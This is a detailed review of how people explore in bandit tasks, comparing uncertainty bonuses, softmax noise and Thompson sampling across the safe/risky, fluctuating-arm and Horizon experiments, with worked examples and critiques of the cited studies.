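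Softmax at a temperature of 5 gives almost the same answer, but only because its 9 points of fixed noise happen to be close to the Thompson sampler's 8.7. If the player had the same two estimates but was twice as unsure of each, with SDs of 9.0 and 14.9, the softmax player would still pick A 67% of the time, but the Thompson sampler would pick it 58% of the time. If the player had instead seen 30 rewards from each arm and the estimates still differed by 3.6 points, the Thompson sampler would pick A 96% of the time and the softmax player would still pick it 67% of the time. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* makes the same distinction between models, treating noise as a fixed parameter in a UCB rule with softmax and as scaling with total uncertainty in Thompson sampling.

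Thompson sampling does not favour uncertain arms as such, but Fox and colleagues point out that it can lead a player to pick a lower-valued arm more often than a higher-valued one if the belief about the lower-valued arm is wider. This can't happen with two arms and bell-shaped beliefs, because Φ(V / TU) is above one half whenever V is positive, but it can happen with three arms. If two familiar arms have estimates of 52 and SDs of 1, and an unfamiliar arm has an estimate of 50 and an SD of 10, the unfamiliar arm has the highest draw about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. A pure Thompson sampler would then seem to have an uncertainty bonus, so researchers who want to tell noise from a bonus have a good reason to use two arms.

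### A rule with both a bonus and noise

A person might use a bonus and noise together. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed a choice rule for two arms that allows for this. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, write it as

probability of A = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V / TU)

RU (relative uncertainty) is the SD of the belief about A minus the SD of the belief about B, which is −2.9 in the example. The researcher estimates the three weights from a person's choices.

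If w₂ and w₃ are zero, only w₁ × V is left, and the rule is nearly the same as softmax. The noise follows a normal distribution instead of the slightly different one that softmax implies, and its SD is fixed at 1/w₁ points. If only w₃ is zero, the rule is UCB with fixed noise, and the bonus is w₂/w₁ points for each point of SD. Tomov and colleagues describe the rule as pure Thompson sampling when w₂ is zero, but that also requires w₁ to be zero and w₃ to be one. If w₁ is not zero, some of the sensitivity to value does not depend on uncertainty, and if w₃ is not one, the noise is larger or smaller than the beliefs imply.

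For a player with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the value term contributes 0.36 to the choice between arms A and B, the bonus term −0.29 and the Thompson term 0.21. The sum is 0.28, so the player picks A 61% of the time. If the player is twice as unsure about both arms, the value term stays the same, the bonus term doubles to −0.59 and the Thompson term halves to 0.10. The sum becomes negative, and the player picks A only 45% of the time. The greater uncertainty makes this player's choices depend less on value and shifts them toward B.

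It is safer to treat Gershman's hybrid rule as a regression equation than as a description of what goes on in the player's head. Researchers can use it to test whether each of the three quantities helps to predict choices. Tomov and colleagues call it the exact form of the simplest hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling, and the last term, on its own and with a weight of one, is what we get by averaging over all the possible draws. But a player who drew values from the beliefs and then added a bonus of b points per point of SD would pick A with probability Φ((V + b × RU) / TU). In that formula total uncertainty divides the bonus as well, whereas in Gershman's it divides only the value difference.

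The three terms have also led to disagreement over what "random exploration" means, so papers that report on it may have measured different things. In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018) reserve the name for noise that rises with total uncertainty, and treat a person's overall level of noise as something else. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) call the part that depends on V alone "undirected" exploration. Researchers who use the Horizon task instead call it random exploration when people choose more noisily because they have more choices left.

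### Shifted and flattened choice curves

The bonus and the uncertainty-dependent noise change the choice curve in different ways. This curve plots how often a player picks A against how much better A looks. The table gives three points on the curve for players whose beliefs are as wide as those given for arms A and B, and for players whose beliefs are twice as wide. The bonus in the last two rows is one point per point of SD, and the softmax temperature is 5 throughout.

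| Rule and SDs of the beliefs about A and B | A looks 10 points worse | Equal estimates | A looks 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, any SDs | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Thompson sampling, 4.5 and 7.4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Thompson sampling, 9.0 and 14.9 | 28% | 50% | 72% |
| Softmax with a bonus, 4.5 and 7.4 | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| Softmax with a bonus, 9.0 and 14.9 | 4% | 24% | 70% |

When a Thompson sampler becomes less sure, the curve's slope flattens, as both ends move toward 50% and the middle stays where it was. When a player with a bonus becomes less sure, the probability of choosing A falls at every point, because B is the more uncertain arm and its bonus has grown more than A's. The curve keeps its shape but shifts sideways, which changes the intercept. This player is indifferent when A looks 2.9 points better in the first case and 5.9 points better in the second.

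A researcher could not tell an uncertainty bonus from Thompson-like noise using only the right-hand column, because 72% and 70% are nearly the same. They would need the whole choice curve, preferably compared across conditions that change only RU or only TU. Swapping which arm is uncertain reverses RU and leaves TU unchanged, so only a bonus should shift the curve. Making two equally uncertain arms more uncertain by the same amount raises TU and leaves RU at zero, so only Thompson-like noise should change the curve. Experiments with safe and risky options use these two comparisons.

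A flatter curve can have a duller cause, though. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras note that people may simply learn less well when both arms are unpredictable. The researcher plots choices against values from a model such as the Kalman filter, not against the values in the player's head, and if those differ, the player will look noisy. Imagine someone who always takes the arm that looks better to them, but whose sense of the difference misses the filter's by a random amount with an SD of 8.7 points. Their choice curve would be exactly that of a Thompson sampler with a TU of 8.7. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras therefore put more weight on a model comparison, in which the V/TU term has to improve the prediction of single choices. That is a harder test than a difference in slope between conditions. But errors in learning may well be larger on the trials where total uncertainty is high, and then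 the V/TU term would partly pick them up too. (Whether the noise in people's choices is random at all is a separate dispute.)

### Why a player might choose noisily

When choosing between arms A and B, a Thompson sampler gives up 3.6 points on about a third of choices, or 1.2 points per choice on average. Thompson sampling also can't be the best policy. Each arm has a total value to the player, which includes both the likely immediate reward and the usefulness of what they learn. The value of choosing at random is an average of these totals, so it can't exceed the highest one. A player who could work out the totals would therefore have no reason to randomize, except to break a tie. Exploration doesn't require noise either, since a UCB rule explores without it.

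The argument assumes that the player remembers everything relevant. Fox and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails for players who react only to what they currently see in a world they can't fully observe. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the player forgets each attempt as soon as it is over. A player who always tries the same door has an even chance of never finding the prize, while one who chooses at random will almost certainly find it within ten attempts. The example shows that noise can make up for a lack of memory, but people in bandit tasks remember a good deal, so this can be only part of the explanation for their noisy choices.

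The most common defence of noise is that it takes little computation. Epsilon-greedy and softmax need only the estimates, whereas a bonus also requires the player to keep track of uncertainty. But always taking the best-looking arm takes even less computation, so this defence can only explain why people would explore by noise once they have some reason to explore. It also doesn't cover Thompson sampling, for which the player needs a whole belief about each arm. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* accordingly counts Thompson sampling, along with UCB, among the computationally demanding strategies. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* calls it an elegant heuristic, because a player who already has the beliefs only needs to draw once from each and compare the draws. Both descriptions seem to have some merit, because maintaining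 the beliefs is demanding even though drawing from them is easy.

Binz and Endres's *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (2019) made the idea of limited resources more precise. They trained neural networks to play two-armed games of ten choices and penalized the networks to varying degrees for complexity. The most heavily penalized networks chose mainly by estimated value, and with lighter penalties their strategies came closer to that of an unrestricted network. Binz and Endres then compared the networks with 44 people from an earlier experiment of Gershman's. Different people resembled networks with different penalties, and for 42 of them the networks as a family predicted choices much better than a rule based on value alone. This suggests that strategies that look poor may be the best a limited learner can find. The study is less informative about noise, because each network always took the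 arm it valued more.

A better reason for noise is that it keeps a player from settling too early. Suppose arm B pays 55 points on average, arm A pays 52, and the single reward of 48 from B was bad luck. A greedy player keeps choosing A, gets about 52 points each time, and never revises the low estimate of B. This loses the player an average of three points per choice for the rest of the game. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* describes this failure of the greedy rule, and calls the random choices in epsilon-greedy "dithering". With ε at 0.2, the player would go back to B about once in ten choices and would eventually find out how good it is.

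Even after learning that B is better, an epsilon-greedy player keeps taking A on one choice in ten, which lowers their average score by 0.3 points per choice. They could reduce the noise over time, but they would need to know how fast. If they reduce it too quickly, an unlucky start can still mislead them permanently, and if they reduce it too slowly, they keep wasting choices. A Thompson sampler avoids most of this problem because the noise shrinks automatically as their beliefs become more certain.

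A bonus also keeps a player from settling too early, and it sends them to the arms they know least about, but Tomov and colleagues argue that a bonus and noise work better together. They simulated players on the bandits their participants had faced, with weights fitted to the participants' choices. Simulated players with the hybrid rule did better than those with UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and those with softmax did worst. Tomov and colleagues conclude that people use both strategies and ought to.

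The simulations support the ranking of the strategies more strongly than the claim about how people ought to choose. Unlike strict UCB players, who always take the highest-scoring arm, the UCB players in this comparison had fixed noise, so they made careless choices even between arms they knew well. Adding the V/TU term lets a player choose more precisely when total uncertainty is low, and the hybrid's advantage may come largely from this. The simulations therefore don't show that a player with a good bonus and no noise would benefit from adding noise.

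### Simple programs that benefit from noise

In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) asked instead which strategies a player would end up with if complicated ones were penalized. They wrote each strategy as a small computer program with two parts, one that updates a short memory after each reward and one that turns the memory into a choice. The building blocks included addition, comparison, "if", softmax and "take the largest". A computer then searched for short programs that earned a lot of reward. Each whole number counted as half as probable as the one before it, so large constants also made a program count as longer.

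In a two-armed game of 20 choices, where each arm either gave a reward or did not, win-stay, lose-shift was one of the simplest programs the search found. A program that counted wins for an arm and losses against it earned much more. A program that counted only wins earned slightly more than win-stay, lose-shift when its choices were noisy. Without noise it does badly, because the player stays for good with the first arm that wins, even if that arm then loses nine times out of ten. With noise, the player keeps sampling the other arm, and the better arm collects wins faster. Noise does help here, because it makes up for the losses that the player ignores. The benefit is specific to this kind of program. When Correa and colleagues searched through similar programs that counted only losses, the best one had no noise and amounted to win-stay, lose-shift.

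For a three-armed task with drifting payoffs that other researchers had given to monkeys, the search found programs that chose at random only some of the time. In one, the player repeats a choice that paid and picks at random after a loss. In a more elaborate one, the player stays with an arm that has paid until it loses three times in a row, then tries arms at random, avoiding the last one chosen, until something pays. Fitting a softmax model to such a player would give a moderate amount of noise on every trial, even though the random choices come in bouts.

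Correa and colleagues also used the method to explain why people's first free choice in the Horizon task is noisier when six free choices remain than when only one does. A bonus should grow with the number of choices left, but it is harder to see why noise should. For both game lengths, the search mostly produced a program that adds up the rewards from each arm and feeds the totals into a softmax. If two arms average 52 and 48 points, their totals differ by 8 points after two rewards from each and by 24 after six, so with the same softmax the player becomes more consistent as the game goes on. To make the early choices consistent as well, the program must multiply the totals by a larger constant, which the method penalizes. In a game with one free choice, the larger constant is worth the penalty because there are no later choices. In a long game, the later choices will be fairly consistent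 anyway, so a noisy start matters less. The program therefore reproduces both the noisier first choice in long games and the decline in noise as a long game proceeds.

In this account, noise does not increase the player's earnings. The program version that earned the most in the Horizon task was nearly deterministic, and the noisy version is better only because it is shorter to describe. The explanation therefore depends on the assumption that people find large constants harder to represent. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only the resources needed to represent a program, not those needed to run it. They also note that other theories, which penalize any departure from purely random choice, could explain the same behaviour.

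The program has no measure of uncertainty either. For a given gap between the totals, the player's choices are equally noisy however widely single rewards scatter, so the program does not explain a choice curve that flattens as total uncertainty grows. Correa and colleagues concentrated on games in which the player had seen two rewards from each arm. With three rewards seen from A and one from B, as in the running example, the totals are 156 and 48, and a player who went by them would strongly favour A, the arm they knew better. People's preference for the less familiar arm in long games therefore needs another explanation, such as a bonus.

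## Experiments with safe and risky options

To distinguish an uncertainty bonus from Thompson-like noise, an experimenter needs to control how uncertain the player is about each arm. Gershman did this by making some arms pay the same amount every time. A player learns the payoff of such an arm from one try, but stays uncertain for longer about an arm with variable rewards.

Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, ran two experiments with two-armed bandits. According to Gershman's data files, one arm had variable rewards and the other a fixed reward in the first experiment, and both arms had variable rewards in the second. Both experiments produced evidence of directed and random exploration, and a hybrid model described the choices best. But comparing the slope for one variable arm with the slope for two meant comparing separate experiments. Gershman later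 combined all the pairings in a single experiment, and Tomov and colleagues repeated it while scanning the brains of 31 people.

### The four pairings

Each player in the scanner made ten choices from each of 32 new pairs of arms. Every arm was labelled S for safe or R for risky. A safe arm gave the same number of points each time, while a risky arm's rewards varied around a fixed average with an SD of 4. The averages for both kinds were drawn from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 10. Players were told that the label was unrelated to how good an arm was.

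The two labels give four pairings. The table shows what an ideal learner using the Kalman filter would know after one reward from each arm. The SD of its belief would then be practically zero for a safe arm and 3.7 points for a risky one.

| Left arm, right arm | Relative uncertainty (left minus right) | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, safe | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Safe, risky | −3.7 | 3.7 |
| Risky, risky | 0 | 5.3 |
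| Safe, safe | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in relative uncertainty, so comparing them tests for an uncertainty bonus, which would shift the intercept. The last two differ only in total uncertainty, so comparing them tests for Thompson-like noise, which would flatten the slope when both arms are risky.

The separation holds only on average, because players decide which arm to sample. Before the first choice, the SD is 10 for every arm. If a player then tries one of two safe arms, its SD falls to 0 while the other's stays at 10, and relative uncertainty is as large as it gets in this task.

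### A clear bonus and an uncertain slope

The intercept shifted as the bonus predicts (p = 0.000005). When the two estimates were equal, people favoured the risky arm, whether it was on the left or the right. The slope was lower for two risky arms than for two safe ones, as Thompson sampling predicts, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues attribute the weak result to their small sample and point out that earlier experiments with the same design, including the gene study, found a difference in the same direction. The intercept also differed slightly between the two-risky and two-safe pairs (p = 0.04), which neither theory predicts.

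They then fitted Gershman's hybrid rule to about 9,700 individual choices. All three weights were reliably positive: 0.166 for the value difference (V), 0.175 for relative uncertainty (RU), and 0.005 for the value difference divided by total uncertainty (V/TU). Dividing the RU weight by the V weight gives a bonus of about 1.05 points for each point of SD. If a player knows what the safe arm pays and has had one reward from the risky arm, the risky arm gets a bonus of about 3.9 points. The player would then choose it 74% of the time if the two arms had equal estimated values. After four rewards from the risky arm, the bonus falls to about 2.1 points and the probability to 63%.

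The hybrid described the choices better than UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and both of those did better than softmax. In a separate comparison, the estimated probability that the hybrid was the most common model among the participants was 1.

People with larger weights on RU and on V/TU also chose the better arm more often (correlations of 0.47 and 0.53, respectively). The second correlation is less informative than it seems, because a larger weight on V/TU makes a person favour the arm that looks better more consistently at every level of uncertainty, which would improve almost anyone's score.

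### Information or a taste for risk

A risky arm is harder to learn about, but it is also a bigger gamble. Someone who enjoys variable rewards would prefer it even with nothing left to learn, and that preference would shift the intercept in the same way.

Tomov and colleagues accept that their design did not try to separate an uncertainty bonus from attitudes to risk. They reply that people usually dislike risk, which should push them toward the safe arm, whereas their participants leaned toward the risky one. This rules out a general aversion to risk as the explanation, and it suggests that the true bonus could be larger than the measured one if some participants did dislike risk. But it doesn't rule out the possibility that these participants liked risk.

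The payment rule gave participants a reason to prefer risky arms. At the end, the experimenters drew one trial at random and paid its points in dollars, on top of a fixed fee, but raised any negative result to one dollar. Suppose both arms average −2 points. The safe arm would then always pay one dollar, while the risky arm would sometimes land above zero and would pay about $1.48 on average. A player interested in money should therefore choose the risky arm. Roughly half the arms in the experiment had negative averages. The researchers note that participants still preferred the better arm in every pairing. This shows that they kept trying to earn points, but they could also have favoured risky arms when both averages were low. If the payment rule was responsible, the preference for risky arms should be concentrated in pairs with low averages, which would be easy to check in the data.

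For some choices in the design, a taste for risk and a bonus for estimation uncertainty make different predictions. The table gives the predictions for a player whose estimates of the two arms are equal.

| Situation | Player with an uncertainty bonus | Player who likes variable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One risky and one safe arm, neither tried | No preference | Risky arm |
| One risky and one safe arm, only the risky one tried | Safe arm | Risky arm |
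| One risky and one safe arm, both tried | Risky arm | Risky arm |
| Two safe arms, one tried | Untried arm | No preference |

The intercept test relies on the labels, so it combines choices from the first three situations, and most choices in a game of ten come after the player has tried both arms. The hybrid regression is somewhat less affected because it uses the relative uncertainty (RU) on each trial, which changes sign in the second situation. It also uses the pairs of safe arms, where observation noise can't attract players. But it pools all of these choices and has no separate term for the label, so a preference for risk could still inflate the weight on RU.

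The first row also relates to Piray's result that, for a given belief, more observation noise never raises the value of exploring an arm. Someone who wanted information would have a slight reason to try the safe arm first, because one choice reveals its exact reward. Choosing the risky arm first would be hard to explain as information seeking.

Fan and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing the source of the uncertainty. They used "stable" and "fluctuating" arms. Individual rewards varied equally around the current average on both kinds, but the average of a fluctuating arm drifted during the block. This drift made players less sure of the average without adding observation noise. The researchers ran the task online with 501 people and then again with 484, and each person made up to 300 choices.

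In both experiments, people favored the fluctuating arm (p = 0.013 and p = 0.001) and the weight on relative uncertainty was positive. This is the best evidence from this family of tasks that the uncertainty bonus is more than a liking for noisy rewards. It also supports half of Piray's prediction, that people should explore volatile arms more. The experiments did not vary observation noise, so they did not test the other half.

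The preference for the fluctuating arm was very small, however. Based on the intercepts of the first experiment, people with equal estimates for the two arms chose the left arm 50.6% of the time when it was the fluctuating one and 48.2% when the right arm was. The large samples make it possible to detect a preference of one or two percentage points. Individual preferences could also be larger than this average, because the intercept combines people who seek uncertainty with people who avoid it.

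Equal observation noise also doesn't make the arms' next rewards equally predictable. In the running example, single rewards from both arms scatter with an SD of 8, but the player is less sure of B's average. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives the next reward an SD of 9.2 points for A and 10.9 for B. A person who likes surprises therefore has a reason to choose B, or a fluctuating arm, even on the last trial, when information is useless. Fan and colleagues conclude that their participants responded to uncertainty about the averages and not merely to variable outcomes. The experiment supports this if "variable outcomes" means observation noise, but it can't show that people wanted the information for later use. Testing that requires changing how useful the information is.

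The same person can also want information and dislike variable outcomes. Fan and colleagues found that people who reported more physical symptoms of anxiety, such as trembling or sweating, had a smaller weight on relative uncertainty. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* found seemingly the opposite, that anxious people sought more information in a task where it had no practical use. To reconcile the results, the paper cites work by Bennett and colleagues in which highly anxious people were more willing to pay for information and, independently, less willing to accept high-variance outcomes. Choosing the uncertain arm in a bandit task brings both information and a more variable outcome, so the fitted bonus reflects only the net effect of the two preferences. The paper also suggests that the difference could arise because there is no charge for information in the bandit task.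 When information was free in the paper's own task, people with more physical anxiety wanted less of it.

### How far V and V/TU overlap

Testing the claim that people choose more randomly when total uncertainty is high requires separating the effects of V and V/TU. If total uncertainty were constant, V/TU would be V divided by a constant, and the data could not show which one people used. Total uncertainty varies here because the pairings of options differ and because it falls as people observe rewards.

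Tomov and colleagues tested whether the hybrid rule's weights could be estimated separately by simulating the rule 1,000 times on the pairs of arms their participants had faced. The correlation between the true and recovered weights was above 0.99, and the recovered weights were not correlated with one another. But they drew the true weights from a normal distribution with an SD of about 3.2, while the weights they fitted to people were 0.166, 0.175 and 0.005. The method may therefore still have trouble distinguishing a weight as small as 0.005 from zero, and a simulation with weights close to the human ones would be more relevant. Later work has measured how much the weights trade off against one another in real data.

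Safe arms cause another problem because they can make V/TU very large. The Kalman filter fails if observation noise is exactly zero, so the researchers gave safe arms a variance of 0.00001. After one visit to each of two safe arms, total uncertainty is about 0.0045 points. If one arm's estimated value is five points higher, V/TU is about 1,100, compared with 0.95 for two risky arms with the same difference after one reward from each.

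We can put both numbers into the fitted rule, assuming the researchers entered the quantities as their formulas define them. For either pair of arms, the value term adds 0.83 to the sum that determines the choice. The V/TU term adds about 5.6 for the safe arms and 0.005 for the risky arms. The V/TU term therefore makes almost no difference except when the player is choosing between two safe arms and has already tried both.

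The positive weight on V/TU then means little more than that people choose more consistently when they know exactly what reward each arm gives. A Thompson sampler would do this, but so would anyone who makes errors in averaging noisy rewards, since two safe arms require no averaging. The weight is not good evidence that choice noise rises in proportion to total uncertainty when all the arms are somewhat uncertain. We can also infer less from the model comparison, because the hybrid differs from a UCB rule with fixed noise only in the V/TU term.

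Another group also had trouble with V/TU. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* used the safe and risky task over several weeks and replaced this term with sign(V)/TU, which made the model easier to fit and improved its fit to an independent dataset. For a given TU, the new term has the same value whether an arm looks one point better or ten, so it overlaps less with V. But a player who follows this rule is no longer Thompson sampling, because Thompson sampling depends on the size of the difference. The paper still treats the weight on the new term as a measure of random exploration, but its values are not directly comparable with those from the original rule.

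The stable and fluctuating arms provide a fairer test, because every reward is noisy and total uncertainty is never close to zero. Fan and colleagues found a clearly positive weight on V/TU in both experiments, and the hybrid model beat both simpler versions and models with a constant learning rate. They also report that people chose more randomly between two fluctuating arms than between two stable ones, but they call the choice curve for the fluctuating arms "steeper", when more random choice means a flatter curve. The positive weight on V/TU agrees with more random choice, so "steeper" may be a slip, but the reported slopes are not safe evidence until someone clarifies this.

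Total uncertainty also depends on the stage of the game. With two risky arms in the scanner task, it starts at 14.1 points and falls to about 2.5 after five rewards from each. A player who becomes more consistent toward the end for some other reason, perhaps because few choices remain, would therefore also get a positive weight on V/TU. Comparing pairings avoids this problem because every pairing has the same ten trials. The differences between pairings in the stable and fluctuating task also remained when the researchers used only trials 4 to 10, so the first few choices alone do not explain them.

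### Whether people feel the uncertainty that the models calculate

RU and TU in these analyses are calculated for an ideal learner who knows the SD of the rewards, remembers every outcome and updates perfectly. A participant who has forgotten a safe arm's reward is uncertain about it again, but the model's SD for that arm would still be practically zero.

In their second experiment, Fan and colleagues asked participants at the end of each block to predict the next reward from an arm and rate their confidence in the prediction from 0 to 10. The predictions followed the ideal learner's estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.72. Confidence fell as the ideal learner's uncertainty rose, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.24). The difference in a person's confidence between the two arms correlated more strongly with the ideal learner's relative uncertainty (0.42). The correlation for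 single ratings may be weaker partly because people use the scale differently, with some giving an 8 where others in the same position would give a 5. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from another largely removes that problem.

People seem to know which arm they are less sure about, but they track uncertainty less accurately than value. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found similarly imperfect tracking in its card task, where confidence in correct answers fell as the ideal learner's uncertainty rose, but confidence in wrong answers changed less.

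If the model measures uncertainty with error, the fitted weight on uncertainty will usually be too small. A weak bonus could therefore mean that people care little about uncertainty or that the model has misjudged how uncertain they feel. The second explanation may apply to participants with more physical anxiety, whose confidence ratings differed less between the two arms than the ideal learner's uncertainty would imply. A smaller perceived difference would produce a smaller bonus even if they valued information as much as everyone else. Fan and colleagues collected ratings only at the end of a block because they worried that asking on every trial would change how people explored, so they could not test this explanation directly.

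Tomov and colleagues looked for brain activity that tracked participants' uncertainty. Relative uncertainty was associated with activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and total uncertainty with activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further back. They chose these regions based on an earlier study by Badre and colleagues. In the whole-brain analysis, the association with relative uncertainty did not survive correction for the number of locations tested. The dorsolateral region did not respond significantly more to total than to relative uncertainty (p = 0.09), so the distinction between the two regions' roles is less clear than the paper's summary suggests.

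They then used these signals to estimate each participant's uncertainty on each trial and added the estimates to the hybrid rule. Fit was measured by a score that penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Adding the estimate of total uncertainty lowered the score from 6,410 to 6,359, while adding the estimate of relative uncertainty lowered it only to 6,407. The signals, mainly the one for total uncertainty, therefore contain information about people's choices that the ideal-learner model does not capture. That information may reflect something other than uncertainty, such as lapses in attention, which could have changed both the brain signal and the consistency of people's choices.

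## Experiments that vary the number of choices left

People who try an uncertain arm to learn about it should do so less often when they have few choices left in which to use what they learn. The experiments with safe and risky arms did not test this, because they did not vary the length of a game. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon task, which varies game length. Geana's doctoral thesis, *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (2015), describes the same experiment in more detail.

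### The design of the task

Participants play a long series of games, each with a new pair of slot machines. One machine pays 40 or 60 points on average, and the other pays 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points more or less than that. Each reward is a whole number between 1 and 100, and rewards vary around the machine's average with an SD of 8. The averages stay the same throughout each game. Participants are told this, and also that one machine is always better on average and that rewards are equally variable throughout the experiment.

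After the four forced choices, participants have seen either one reward from one arm and three from the other (an unequal-information game) or two from each (an equal-information game). They then make one free choice (a short game, or "horizon 1") or six (a long game, or "horizon 6"). The height of the machines on the screen shows from the start how long the game will last. In the original version, earlier rewards stay visible, so participants don't have to remember them.

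In an unequal game, the arm with one reward is the more informative choice. Wang and Wilson point out that choosing it doubles the number of rewards seen from that arm, while choosing the other adds only a third. If a player starts with no expectations, one more reward from arm B in the running example reduces the SD of the belief about B from 8.0 to 5.7 points, while one more from arm A reduces the SD for A from 4.6 to 4.0. The player can use what they learn about B on the next five choices in a long game, but not in a short game, because the next game has new machines.

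The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because participants' own preferences have not yet made value and uncertainty correlated. Participants have also seen the same kind of evidence by then in short and long games, so the only systematic difference is the number of choices left. Short games have no later free choices to compare with those in long games.

People also seem to do most of their thinking at the first free choice. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021), participants took about 0.4 seconds over most of the forced choices and about 0.7 seconds over the first free one.

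### The logistic model

The standard model of the first free choice is a softmax rule with a bonus. Feng and colleagues write it as

probability of left = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + bonus × ΔI + side bias) / (√2 × σ)))

ΔR is the average reward seen from the left arm minus the average seen from the right arm. ΔI is +1 if the left arm has shown only one reward, −1 if the right arm has, and 0 in an equal-information game. The side bias accounts for any preference for one side of the screen, and σ is the decision noise. Researchers estimate the three fitted quantities, all in points, separately for short and long games.

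The bonus is the number of points by which the less familiar arm can look worse and still be chosen half the time. The quantity √2 × σ plays the same role as the softmax temperature. Some papers leave out the √2, which makes their noise estimates about 1.4 times as large for the same choices but does not change the bonus.

The table gives the probability of choosing arm B when B is on the left and the player has no side bias. The model uses plain averages, so A looks better by 4 points (52 against 48), not by the 3.6 points of the Kalman filter. The bonus of 8 points is close to what people showed in the long games of the original experiment, and the other values are for illustration.

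| Game | Bonus | Decision noise (σ) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 33% |
| Long, if only the noise increased | 0 | 8 | 41% |
| Long, if only the bonus increased | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Long, if both increased | 8 | 8 | 59% |

More noise makes this player choose B more often when there is no bonus and less often when there is one, because noise always moves the probability toward 50%. An increase from 33% to 41% could by itself come from either doubled noise or a slightly larger bonus, and separating the two takes many games with different values of ΔR. The equal-information games provide another check, because the bonus drops out of the formula, leaving only σ and the side bias.

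Researchers can also measure both kinds of exploration without a model. For directed exploration, they count how often people choose the less familiar arm in unequal games, and for random exploration, how often people choose the arm with the lower observed average in equal games. In each case, the measure is the increase in that frequency from short games to long ones.

### People change both the bonus and the noise

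Wilson, Geana and colleagues recruited 31 Princeton students and included 30 in the statistical tests. Each student played 320 games, half of them short and half long. In long games, participants were equally likely to choose either arm when the less familiar one looked about 8 points worse. This bonus for the less familiar arm was larger in long games than in short ones (p < 0.0001), and so was decision noise (p < 0.00000001). Of the 30 participants, 25 had a larger bonus in long games and 28 had more noise.

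Noise increased by about the same amount in equal and unequal games. A misjudged bonus could make choices look noisy in unequal games, but it can't explain the increase in equal games, where both arms are equally informative.

Over the six free choices of a long game, the noise fell again. If people use noise to explore, they should reduce it as the remaining choices run out. But they also learn more about the arms as they play, so any noise from misjudging the averages would shrink anyway. The comparison of first free choices does not have this problem.

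Both effects have replicated well. Feng and colleagues found them in 46 people, Wang and Wilson found them in 65, and *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports them in pooled data from 1,392 people.

### Comparison with an optimal planner

The games are short enough for a computer to work out the best policy. Geana simulated a player who follows that policy and fitted the logistic model to the simulated choices, so the player's bonus can be compared directly with people's. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) give the optimal bonus as 0 points in short games and 3 points in long games, with no decision noise in either.

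The figure of 3 points agrees with the running example. Five choices remain after the first free choice of a long game, and trying B is worth about 0.7 points for each of them, or 3.5 in total. The player gives up slightly more than that, 3.6 points, by trying B, so the player should stay with A. A person with a bonus of 8 points would try B more often than not.

In the original experiment, people's bonus in long games was in the right direction but more than twice as large as it should have been. Phelps and colleagues note that younger adults often have a larger bonus than the planner. In their own data, younger adults picked the truly better arm less often on the first free choice of a long game than on the only free choice of a short one, and their accuracy then rose as the long game went on. Some loss of reward on the first choice is normal when gathering information, but people gave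 up more than the information was worth.

The extra noise is harder to justify. Geana suggests that noise might make up for a wrongly set bonus. It could help someone who would otherwise neglect the uncertain arm because their bonus is too small, but the participants' bonus was too large. The suggestion also doesn't explain why noise increased in the equal-information games, where the bonus plays no part. Choosing the arm with the lower average in those games earns fewer points and gives the player no more information than choosing the other arm.

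An explanation based on limited resources fits better. Correa and colleagues propose that people make a noisier first choice in long games as a side effect of using a simple strategy, rather than in order to learn.

### Gains and losses

Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, changed the task so that participants sometimes tried to lose as few points as possible. In one block of 160 games, the machines added points as usual. In another, they subtracted points, with averages around −40 or −60. The researchers tested 39 people and excluded five who did not perform reliably above chance.

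Switching from gains to losses might affect exploration because people often treat risky losses differently from risky gains. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. A gamble over gains therefore seems worse than receiving its average payoff for certain, while a gamble over losses seems better than losing its average amount for certain. People should then avoid uncertain arms when choosing between gains and prefer them when choosing between losses. This preference doesn't depend on what they could learn from a choice, so it should be equally strong in short and long games.

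This is roughly what happened. Participants chose the less familiar arm more often with losses than with gains, in both short and long games. The simple count gave only weak evidence of this (p = 0.046, one-sided), but the fitted model gave a probability of about 99% that the bonus was larger with losses. The increases in the bonus and in noise from short to long games were each similar in the two blocks, though with 34 people the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between blocks.

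Prospect theory explained the baseline preference poorly. Because its curve is steepest and most bent near zero, the theory predicts that people avoid uncertain gains and seek uncertain losses most when the amounts are small. In both blocks, their preference for the less familiar arm should therefore be stronger when rewards are higher, for example at −40 than at −60. Krueger and colleagues found instead that this preference weakened as rewards improved, and adding this relationship to the model improved its fit considerably.

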